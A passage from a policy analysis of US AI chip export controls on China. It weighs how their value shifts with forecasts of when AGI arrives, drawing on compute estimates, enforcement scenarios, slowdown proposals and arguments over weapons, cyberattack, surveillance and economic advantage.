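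The other main difficulty is escalation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity, and note that cyberattacks might not be enough. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly, a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis. The threat could therefore fail to stop a project in its early stages, when it is least credible, and be too dangerous to carry out later.

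To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, develop better cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and build data centres far from cities. These measures could prevent some misunderstandings, but governments would still have to agree on which projects justified an attack, and they would often lack the information to decide. Secret sabotage may also fail to deter, because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, and a country that blames a software bug won't learn that its rival was willing to act.

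### Does slowing down require a large lead?

By September 2026, short timelines had become an argument for going slower. Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He thinks current models are very useful for this research, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, the main problem with racing is that AI may arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

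Bauschard explains that Amodei would slow American companies only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If Dan Wang's estimate of a six-to-nine-month lead is right, this rule wouldn't allow the year or two that Amodei wants. The lead that Anthropic hoped for by 2028 would be just about long enough.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack argues that as AI takes over more work, extra chips increasingly serve as extra researchers, workers and soldiers, so the United States could slow the development of new models and still get more from AI than China does.

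Parrack considers whether China might pool its compute when the United States can't. If five American companies split nine units of compute equally, each would have 1.8 units, against one unit for a single Chinese project. The nine-to-one national advantage would then be less than two to one between individual projects, where it matters most. The advantage also depends partly on chip controls, which Anthropic credits along with American and allied innovation. Smuggling or looser rules could therefore shrink it during a slowdown.

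American companies would also have to slow down together. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht says the companies would first have to agree on what to limit, such as models' abilities or the compute used to develop new models. He warns that almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer refused. A lead also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it for safety. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium.

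The claim that the United States needs a large lead to slow down is therefore too broad. It holds if the United States slows down alone and China can keep advancing without copying American models. If China also agreed to slow down and inspectors could check that it had, the United States might not need a lead.

### Do chip controls make an agreement harder?

China has little reason to accept a slowdown that keeps it behind. Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that it won't agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Amodei's plan is open to this objection because he wants cooperation on safety while export controls stay in force. Xiao Qian, an AI governance researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, as Stan reported. Chinese experts quoted by Qi in the state-run Global Times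 said that Americans who wanted to slow AI and those who opposed a moratorium shared the aim of containing China. The newspaper had reason to choose such experts, but their complaint is easy to understand.

A larger American lead gives American researchers time to work on safety, but it could also make war more likely. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the companies' work before their advantage became lasting.

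Salib and Goldstein still want the United States to pressure China, using "the threat of throttling" as a bargaining chip for a deal in which both countries pace their AI development. The threat gives China a reason to agree only if the United States would drop it once China complied. Controls that stay in place whatever China does can protect a lead, but they offer China nothing in return for slowing down.

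Scott Singer thinks Beijing's position might also change once Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that an agreement could work without trust if it included shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The think tank IFP recommends using the existing US-China dialogue on AI to prepare ways of checking compliance.

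Singer cautions that the science of verification is young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible. If inspectors need two years to develop reliable methods and AI becomes dangerous in one, an agreement will come too late unless someone slows AI development first. That is a reason for the United States to give up part of its lead before China has agreed to anything.

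## How does the value of chip controls change with the date AGI arrives?

Chip controls are most valuable if AGI arrives after they have reduced China's supply of compute but before Chinese chipmakers have made up the loss. If AGI arrives sooner, a new control won't have had time to work, so an earlier forecast doesn't always strengthen the case for one. If AGI arrives much later, the control may have helped China by giving its chipmakers more customers and a stronger reason to improve.

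### An example with made-up numbers

Suppose the United States stops selling AI chips to China today. Chinese laboratories still have the chips they already bought, so the ban makes no difference to their models for two years. Without the ban, China's own industry would take 12 years to match American chips. The ban lets Chinese chipmakers earn more money, so they catch up in nine years.

The ban is useful from year 2 to year 9, because China has fewer chips than it would without the ban. From year 9 to year 12 the ban backfires, because China has its own supply, whereas without the ban it would still depend on chips that the United States could cut off in a crisis. After year 12 the ban makes no difference, because China would have its own supply either way.

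Three forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive. The table gives the chance each of them sees of it arriving by a given year. The middle forecaster is the made-up one from earlier, who sees a 10% chance of AGI within two years and a 50% chance within six.

| Forecaster | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 9 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Middle | 10% | 40% | 50% | 65% | 75% |
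| Late | 2% | 5% | 6% | 9% | 12% |

The chance that AGI arrives between two dates is the chance that it arrives by the later date minus the chance that it arrives by the earlier one. For the middle forecaster, the chance that it arrives while the ban is useful is 65% minus 10%, or 55%, and the chance that it arrives after the ban has backfired is 75% minus 65%, or 10%. The next table repeats this calculation under different assumptions, with the useful period first and the backfired period second.

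| Assumptions | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban works after 2 years, China catches up in year 9 | 40% / 2% | 55% / 10% | 7% / 3% |
| Ban works after 5 years, China catches up in year 9 | 10% / 2% | 25% / 10% | 4% / 3% |
| Ban works after 2 years, China catches up in year 6 | 35% / 7% | 40% / 25% | 4% / 6% |
| Ban works after 5 years, China catches up in year 6 | 5% / 7% | 10% / 25% | 1% / 6% |

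Under the first set of assumptions, the middle forecaster has a better reason to support the ban than the early one, who thinks AGI will probably arrive before the ban has much effect. The late forecaster sees little chance of AGI in either period, and the ban costs the same in lost sales regardless of the forecast, so this forecaster would need some other reason to support it.

How long the ban takes to work matters most to the early forecaster, whose estimate of the chance that it helps falls from 40% to 10% if it takes five years. The year China catches up matters more to the late forecaster, who thinks the ban is more likely to backfire than to help if that happens in year 6. If the ban works slowly and China catches up quickly, all three forecasters, including the early one, should expect the ban to do more harm than good.

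Whether the ban backfires also depends on when China would catch up without it. If China would match American chips in year 9 anyway, the ban never backfires. Critics who say that controls speed up China's chip industry therefore need to show that the industry is growing faster than it would if China could buy American chips, not just that it is growing rapidly.

In the example, AGI arriving in the backfired period does as much harm as AGI arriving in the useful period does good, and China's shortage is either total or absent. In practice, shortages vary in size and chip controls work at different speeds.

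### How long do controls take to work?

Sceptics of chip policy sometimes argue that if AGI is coming soon, it is too late to change where chips are, because factories take years to build. If AGI is decades away, they say, chips will end up wherever they earn the most money, and countries will gain more from using AI well than from owning the hardware.

The first half of the dilemma is mostly right about factories. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and took almost five years to start production. But governments can also restrict finished chips, and that works much faster. A company needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. A ban on chips should therefore start to affect new models after one to two and a half years. The effect on how many copies of existing models a company can run comes even sooner.

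Limits on chipmaking machines take longer to work. The Chinese foundry SMIC has been unable to get EUV machines since 2019, and the effect on its chips was clear by about 2023. AI developers face the shortage a year or two later, so the full effect takes about five years. If Congress passed the MATCH Act at the end of 2026, most of its effect on Chinese AI would come after 2030. Its limits on servicing might work sooner, since lithography machines need regular maintenance. Someone who expects AI to automate its own development in 2035 therefore has good reason to care about the act, while someone who expects this in 2027 has little.

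The dilemma also leaves out the years between "soon" and "decades away". Many forecasters think AGI could well arrive between about 2029 and the late 2030s, when both kinds of control would have had time to work.

The United States first restricted AI chips four years ago, so much of the delay is over for existing controls. Officials in late 2026 are mostly deciding whether to enforce or loosen them, and loosening them can help China quickly. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire estimated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would get more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If four Chinese companies split the chips, each could build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one then operating.

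Sales on that scale haven't happened, but the value of preventing them depends on when AGI arrives. A boost of two or three years could be decisive if AGI arrives in 2028. It would probably matter much less in 2045, because the H200s will have been out of use for more than a decade.

Controls may also have more effect as training runs get bigger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) calculates that a Chinese company might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The larger cluster uses more power, and dividing a training run among so many chips is harder. A company can accept this for a small model, but the extra chips and engineering become a serious problem when the best models need hundreds of thousands of chips to begin with.

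### When might Chinese chips catch up?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's output will be able to do as many operations per second as 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Nvidia's output as many as 23 million, so Huawei will make less than 4% as much computing power.

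Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's output. Huawei has relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

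Chinese memory production is growing fast, so from 2028 the weakness of Huawei's chips should limit China more than memory supply does. Epoch AI expects these chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, partly because China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before then. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to do the same with much finer circuits.

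McGuire reached similar conclusions from Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans. He calculated that even if Huawei made twice as many chips as the highest public estimates suggested, its output would be 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Even if Huawei made a hundred times more chips by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's. McGuire wants to keep the controls, but Epoch AI's separate estimate for 2026 is close to his. The figures Anthropic cited in May match McGuire's, so they are probably not independent evidence.

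In *Escape Velocity*, the consultancy Futurum expects a much earlier change, with China's AI industry breaking free in 2027 to 2028 and memory output at the Chinese company CXMT growing about twentyfold in eleven quarters. But it also thinks SMIC can't get far beyond its present methods without EUV machines.

Part of this disagreement may come from different ideas of what counts as catching up. China could become able to make every part of an AI chip without foreign suppliers while its chips were still several years behind. The United States could then no longer cut China off completely, but would still have far more compute. If AGI arrived at that point, the controls could still be useful to those who want to preserve the compute gap, but not to those who want the power to cut off China's supply.

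None of these estimates gives a year when Chinese chips will match American ones. If Epoch AI is right, it won't be before 2030, but it could be 2032 or 2045.

How much the controls bring that year forward is also uncertain. A memory shortage limits Huawei's output, so it can probably sell every AI chip it makes with or without American competition. Controls on finished chips may do little to raise that output for now, though they could let Huawei charge more and help it pay for factories that open later. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines directly reduce its output, but they are the most likely to speed up China's progress in the long run, because they give Chinese toolmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from ASML and others.

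China's response to American chip offers gives some evidence of what it would do without controls. McGuire thinks Beijing's refusal to import H20 chips was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. If so, China would have bought many American chips without the controls, and its own industry might have grown more slowly. If Beijing was instead protecting Huawei, China would have built up its own industry anyway, and the controls have hurt the United States less than critics think.

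### How much compute does China have?

Chinese companies can also use chips they didn't make. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in 2026 that they had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. A second researcher got nearly the same answer by working backwards from the compute needed to train and run Chinese models. The 2.8 million was about 14% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had produced.

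ChinaTalk divided the total by source:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented outside China | 1,026,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |

By this count, rented and smuggled chips gave China slightly more than half of its compute. Enforcement could therefore make a large difference, because the United States can act against both without waiting for a shortage of machines to affect Chinese factories. But it can't easily take back chips already in China, so stopping smugglers would mainly slow future growth.

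The smuggling figure is particularly uncertain. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the discovery of a single alleged plot. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, that is roughly a million H100s. Some of the difference may be chips that arrived in 2026.

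Estimates of the compute gap between the United States and China vary almost as much. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expected the 2024 ratio of five to one to change little through 2027. In October 2026, Parrack put the ratio at nine to one. The ratio can change considerably depending on whether researchers count chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia as Chinese.

### How far could strict enforcement widen the gap?

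In late November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other organisations in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, but it was still unclear whether the government would keep tightening its controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two directions it could take. In the first, President Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud companies. In the second, the United States strictly enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and stops licensing H200 sales. Rhodium, a research firm, compares the compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies:

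| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium estimates that the 2027 gap would be about 6:1 without strict enforcement, so enforcement would double it within roughly a year. That doubling is plausible if rented and smuggled chips provide about half of China's compute. By 2030, the growth of China's own chip industry matters more than American policy, and the gap under strict enforcement could be anywhere from 5:1 to 17:1.

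In both 2030 columns, strict enforcement leaves China further behind. But this comparison assumes that Chinese output grows at the same speed under both policies. Suppose instead that strict enforcement makes it grow quickly, and that it would grow slowly if Chinese companies could rent American chips. The gap in 2030 is then 5 to 1 under both policies. Strict enforcement would have given the United States a larger lead for about three years, but might leave it with a smaller one after 2030.

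On these numbers, someone who expects AGI before 2030 should prefer strict enforcement even if it greatly speeds up Chinese chipmaking. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 needs to know how much of the growth in China's chipmaking the controls would cause, and Rhodium doesn't estimate that. Rhodium thinks American policy will most likely stay muddled, and it expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance even then. This suggests that the controls may not change China's plans much.

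Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this may let it do research 1.9 times as fast. On that estimate, research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. If strict enforcement halved a Chinese laboratory's compute, it would work at about 70% of its former speed. It would lose about seven months of progress over two years, but less than two months over half a year. A new restriction therefore has little value to someone who expects AGI within months, even if it cuts off chips immediately.

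The value of chip controls also depends on what happens after AGI arrives. Rhodium Group identifies the main dispute as whether full recursive self-improvement would give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. Anthropic and others who want tighter controls think the US has limited time to use its lead in compute. Jensen Huang sees self-improvement as a normal part of AI development and warns that controls will make China self-reliant. If the first country to build AGI can turn a short lead into a lasting one, it matters little if China catches up on chips in 2032. If the effects are gradual, China could still catch up later and benefit from having its own chip industry, even if AGI arrived while the controls were working well.

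A deliberate slowdown would delay AGI's arrival, and a long one could outlast the advantage in chips. The AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 would give Chinese chipmakers another 14 years to catch up, so it would probably have to rely on an agreement with China rather than on that advantage.

### Policies that change with the forecast

The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* says that controls could give the United States a strategic advantage if transformative AI arrives within two or three years. If it takes a decade or more, the centre expects China to develop its own chip production, which would leave the United States with lost revenue and a more independent rival. It presents Dario Amodei as the leading supporter of the first view and the technology analyst Ben Thompson as a supporter of the second.

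The centre adds that if controls make China less dependent on factories in Taiwan, Chinese leaders may think a war there would hurt the United States more than China. A count of chips leaves out this danger, which would grow as Chinese chipmaking improved and so matters more on a long timeline.

But the centre's two cases don't cover AGI arriving between three and ten years from now. On Epoch AI's estimates, China will still be well behind in 2030, so AGI four or five years from now would probably arrive while the controls were working. The centre recommends controls that officials can change as evidence comes in, which makes sense for rules on finished chips. Rules on chipmaking machines need a longer commitment, because most of their benefit comes about five years after the government chooses them.

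In *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, proposed a different way to handle the uncertainty. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* starts from three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence, or stay "bounded and jagged", meaning it is impressive at some tasks but hits limits? Will rivals find breakthroughs hard or easy to copy? Is China racing to build the best models? Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

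Sullivan and Feldman give specific advice on export controls only for the four worlds in which China is racing:

| | Hard to catch up | Easy to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence** | Tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability" | Useless if China has its own computing hardware; otherwise useful for buying time |
| **Bounded AI** | Still valuable, if they don't hinder American sales elsewhere | Less useful, and possibly harmful in extreme cases |

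Public evidence suggests the Chinese state isn't racing to AGI, although some Chinese companies are. If that is right, reality may match one of the four scenarios for which they say least about controls. But they warn that China would probably start racing immediately if the United States reached superintelligence, so officials might want controls in place beforehand.

Sullivan and Feldman's framework also puts superintelligence in 2028 and superintelligence in 2045 in the same world. China would almost certainly still be short of chips in 2028, but by 2045 it may have had its own supply for years. They partly cover this by asking how easy it is to catch up, but officials using the framework would have to answer that question again for each possible date.

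Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, then check how badly their policy would do in the others and whether they could reverse it. By that standard, blocking a chip sale looks safer than approving it, because the government can approve the sale next year but can't recall a chip from China. But if years of controls lead China to build a successful toolmaking industry, lifting the controls won't make that industry disappear.

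Sullivan himself was much less tentative about Trump's approval of H200 sales. "This decision is nuts," he told The New York Times.

In February 2026 Brookings used Sullivan and Feldman's framework to defend that decision. It argued that strict controls had made sense when superintelligence seemed only a few years away and only the United States had the chips needed to build it. But by early 2026, it said, scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", with new models only slightly better on selected tests and users hardly able to tell one company's from another's. Brookings expected most future progress to come from useful applications, in which case controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's biggest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place.

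The plateau did not occur. Anthropic introduced Mythos six weeks later, and METR's measurements of software ability have kept rising quickly. But Brookings made a conditional argument, so this doesn't settle whether the controls should be looser if superintelligence isn't imminent.

Even if superintelligence was not imminent in February 2026, that alone wouldn't justify loosening chip controls. It could still arrive in 2031, when China would probably have less compute because of the controls. Justifying looser controls on grounds of timing requires believing that superintelligence will probably arrive after China has caught up, or never. A permanent plateau in AI progress would meet that requirement, but a pause of two or three years wouldn't.

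The commercial half of the argument also depends on how many chips each side can make. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that Nvidia could barely meet American demand. While that lasts, refusing to sell to China costs Nvidia relatively little, because it can sell most of the same chips elsewhere. Huawei, meanwhile, can't make enough chips to take over the whole Chinese market. The cost that Brookings describes would be greater in the 2030s if chips are plentiful by then and Chinese companies are used to working without Nvidia.

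The lack of a plateau in AI progress doesn't prove that strict controls are right. Brookings argued that a blockade makes sense only if superintelligence is near and building it requires chips that only the United States can supply. Fast progress supports only the first condition. As evidence against the second, Brookings pointed to GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that it said had similar coding abilities to American models and relied entirely on Chinese chips. One good model doesn't show that China could make enough chips to train and run much larger models. But if Chinese companies kept matching American models with a small fraction of the compute, the case for controls would weaken even if AGI were only two years away.

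## Which reasons for chip controls hold if the forecasts are wrong?

If AGI is decades away, the strongest remaining reason for broad limits on AI chips is that better models help hackers. Weapons design, codebreaking and surveillance need too few chips for a national shortage to hinder them much. The economic argument can support selling chips as easily as withholding them.

Ben Buchanan has said that the case for chip controls doesn't depend on assumptions about AGI. To test this, suppose that AGI won't arrive before 2060, but that models still improve somewhat on today's as developers use more compute.

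### Weapons and codebreaking

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that faster chips would help China model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. It defined a supercomputer, roughly, as a machine that can do 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second within a limited space. By Nvidia's published specifications, about 1,500 H100 chips could reach that speed. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, so a machine ten times as fast would need about 0.5% of that total. China's government can supply its weapons laboratories first, leaving ordinary companies to bear most of the shortage.

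Weapons designers once worked with far less computing power than a single modern chip provides. In the late 1990s, when a House investigation raised alarm about American supercomputers in Chinese weapons programmes, a machine that performed two billion operations a second was near the cutting edge, according to Domino Theory's *Remember the JH-7*. Nvidia's H20 chip can perform 296 trillion, roughly 150,000 times as many. The public evidence that China designed its JH-7 fighter-bomber on an American supercomputer is still circumstantial.

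The best argument for broad limits is that buyers can get around narrow ones. The United States blacklisted China's main nuclear weapons laboratory in 1997, but the laboratory bought American chips from resellers in China at least a dozen times from 2020 onwards. The Wall Street Journal found these purchases, and at least 34 of the laboratory's research papers that mentioned American chips, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans*. Chinese organisations can also set up new companies that aren't on the blacklist. According to University of Colorado Boulder (2021), a supercomputing centre co-founded the chip designer Phytium in 2014, a year before the United States blacklisted the centre for nuclear weapons activity. BIS didn't blacklist Phytium until 2021.

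Broad limits on AI chips wouldn't have stopped the nuclear laboratory, though. It used Intel server processors and Nvidia gaming cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban*, and most products of that kind are still below the limits. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* objects more generally that factories produce chips in the billions and that older ones can replace newer ones. This is a good objection to controls on ordinary processors but a weaker one for AI chips, which a few companies make in much smaller numbers. No public evidence shows that the 2022 limits delayed a Chinese weapon.

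Codebreaking is an even weaker reason. A common type of encryption uses a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A million chips, each trying ten billion keys a second, would need more than 500 trillion years on average to find the right one. Extra chips help against weak passwords and old, short keys, but older chips can do much of that work because it divides easily into separate jobs. No one outside the intelligence agencies knows whether the controls have slowed Chinese codebreakers.

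### Military AI and surveillance

Armies can use today's AI to find targets in images, sort intercepted messages and plan supplies. These uses mostly involve running trained models, which takes far less compute than training them. A model with 70 billion parameters fits in the memory of a single H200 chip if each parameter takes up one byte.

Surveillance involves more data but still needs few chips by national standards. Suppose a police agency uses a model with 70 billion parameters to read 10 billion messages a day, each about 100 tokens (word fragments) long. The model does about 140 billion operations per token, two for each parameter. The agency would need about 14,000 H20 chips running at 40% of full speed, which is less than a thousandth of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. A specialised model with one billion parameters would need only about 200 chips.

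Limits on commercial chips are an imprecise way to restrict military and police use, because they mostly affect companies that have nothing to do with the army or police. BIS defends the limits by arguing that China deliberately mixes civilian and military research, so sellers often can't tell where a chip will end up. This is a real difficulty, but the army still needs only a few chips.

Triolo wrote in early 2026 that there was no evidence that a generative AI model had given any army a decisive new ability. He also complained that nobody had done a cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 controls. "Decisive" is a strict test, since a model that only sped up an army's planning could still be worth keeping from a rival. But officials haven't pointed to a Chinese military project that the controls delayed.

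The government's decisions also suggest that military use isn't its overriding worry. It has approved sales of about 880,000 less advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, some of which the Pentagon has linked to China's military, according to the Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

American chips have helped Chinese surveillance. In 2020 The New York Times reported that a computing centre in Urumqi, Xinjiang, used Intel and Nvidia chips to analyse video from the region's cameras. There is no good evidence that Chinese police have done less surveillance since the controls began, and the chips they already had were good enough for recognising faces. Refusing to sell to the police can still be right on moral grounds, but that reason supports a ban on sales to police and their suppliers more than a limit on sales to every Chinese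 company.

### Cyberattack

Cyberattack is different because the best models may be much better at it than the second best. Mythos showed in April 2026 that a model can be dangerously good at finding software flaws without being AGI. Developers need a very large number of chips to train such a model, and attackers need more to run many copies at once. China can't meet this need by reserving a small share of its chips for the army, because a leading laboratory may need most of its compute to build one competitive model.

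If chip controls keep Chinese models several months behind, software companies have several months to use American models to find and fix flaws in their software before Chinese hackers have models as good. This benefit can recur with each new generation of models. It depends on more compute producing better hacking models and on companies fixing their software in time, but not on when AGI arrives.

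However, Chinese hackers can also use American models, and chip controls do nothing to stop that. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. The evidence that the controls help is indirect, because it consists of Chinese laboratories' complaints about a shortage of compute and the fact that their models are still behind. Nobody has shown that the controls have reduced the number of attacks or the damage they do.

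### Economic advantage

Providing AI to a whole economy takes more compute than any of the other uses, so broad chip limits are well suited to holding back China's AI industry. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, argues that holding back that industry is the real motive for the controls and that talk of national security obscures it. He cites a 2025 congressional report that describes US policy since 2018 as an effort to keep the lead in chips and computing while slowing China's competitive capabilities. He also quotes Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who called chip controls the best tool "to outcompete China".

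These quotations show that economic rivalry matters to lawmakers, but their security concerns may still be sincere, because a lead in chips helps with both. In the Export Control Reform Act, Congress treated technological leadership as part of national security, but it also found that leadership requires American companies to be competitive in world markets. Opponents can therefore cite the same law against controls that make those companies lose too many customers.

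The controls have probably cost both sides money. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* found that the controls had significantly restricted China's access to equipment for making next-generation chips. It also found that American firms were losing market share in China and the research revenue that came with it.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang argues that sales make Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while bans force Chinese chipmakers to improve. Much of the dependence comes from software. Developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving them to Huawei's chips takes time and money. While they stay with Nvidia, Huawei has fewer customers, and the United States could cut off their chip supply in a crisis.

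The plan's main weakness is that Beijing understands this too. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and in December 2025 David Sacks, who had supported the sales, told Bloomberg that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours the controls, points out that Beijing has invested heavily in its chip industry since 2014, long before the controls began. China may therefore buy American chips only until it can make its own.

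Huang also complains about lost sales, saying China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". Nvidia spent about a tenth of its revenue on research in its 2025 financial year, so another $50 billion in sales would pay for about $5 billion of research at that rate. But sales to China would add to Nvidia's total only if it had chips to spare. Its revenue rose from $27 billion in its 2023 financial year to $130 billion in 2025 despite the controls.

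The argument about revenue is stronger for American companies that make chipmaking tools. They can't easily replace Chinese factories with other customers, and Triolo says the controls have helped Chinese toolmakers become serious competitors abroad. He cites a 2024 New York Fed study that found export controls impose significant costs on the American firms that make the restricted technology.

The argument that selling chips will keep China dependent on the United States mostly assumes slow AI progress. Rhodium Group likewise finds that people who favour selling tend to play down self-improving AI. If all 880,000 approved chips are H200s and the sellers deliver them, they will add almost a third to ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute. If AI becomes decisive within two or three years, China will have the extra compute when it matters most, and the United States may never get to use its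 leverage. If AGI is decades away, those chips will be scrap by then.

Slow progress toward AGI doesn't by itself justify chip controls, because it gives China decades to replace American chips. Someone who expects AGI soon could still favour selling chips to China if they think that compute matters little or that Chinese laboratories will get the chips anyway.

Triolo discusses a compromise that would return to the kind of sliding scale Sullivan rejected in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security stopped short of that in January 2026 by setting a fixed performance ceiling.

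### Delay, leadership and wide use

Charles Wessner of CSIS argues that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership. His *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, which he co-wrote for CSIS in 2025, takes a similar position and accepts that keeping the most advanced chips from China makes sense for national security.

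People who expect AGI soon can agree with all of this and still want strict controls, because they need only a temporary lead at the right moment. If AGI is decades away, Wessner's point weakens the case for controls much more, because China can use those decades to catch up. The benefit then depends on what the United States does with the time it gains. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) applies the same test and concludes that current policy is failing both to slow China enough and to strengthen American technology.

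The first part of that verdict seems too harsh, at least for chips, since Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, though Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones. FDD replies to critics that controls needn't be perfect to be useful, since they raise China's costs and slow its progress. That is true, but a government still has to weigh the delay against the drawbacks of the controls.

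Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions how much leading in invention matters. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy. In the late 19th century, Germany led in industries such as chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools more widely and training many more ordinary engineers. Japan later led in important parts of electronics but did not overtake the United States, which spread computing more widely.

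If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in the best model matters less than whether hospitals, factories and small businesses learn to use AI well. The United States would then gain more from training people to use AI than from keeping China from developing frontier models.

One reply to Ding's argument is that wide use also takes chips. A country that can't run enough copies of its models will have trouble putting them in every business, so chip controls could slow adoption in China as well as invention. Small, efficient models reduce this effect, and many Chinese developers release such models for anyone to use. The other reply is that AI may come to do its own research, which no earlier technology has done. If this soon speeds up the invention of better AI, history may be a poor guide to how long a lead lasts. Ding's argument is therefore most convincing if AGI is decades away.

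### How each measure holds up

The grades below are judgements about how much of the case for each measure survives without an AGI forecast.

| Measure | Support that remains | Best remaining reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original chip limits | Much, but for a looser limit | Delaying models that are good at cyberattack |
| Limits on chipmaking machines | Most for EUV, less for older machines | Slowing China's production of advanced chips, including for the military |
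| Worldwide licensing | Little | Preventing smuggling through other countries |
| Remote-access rules | Most, as long as the chip limits stay | Stopping companies from getting round those limits |
| Export licences for model weights | Little | Keeping dangerous models from spies |

The case for the 2022 and 2023 chip limits depends more on the forecast that models will keep improving with compute than on the forecast of AGI. If models stopped improving with compute, only the weaker reasons for the limits would remain. If they keep improving slowly, the United States has a reason to stay ahead, but less reason to seek the largest possible lead. A sliding scale that kept China a generation or two behind could give software companies time to fix flaws in their products, with fewer lost chip sales.

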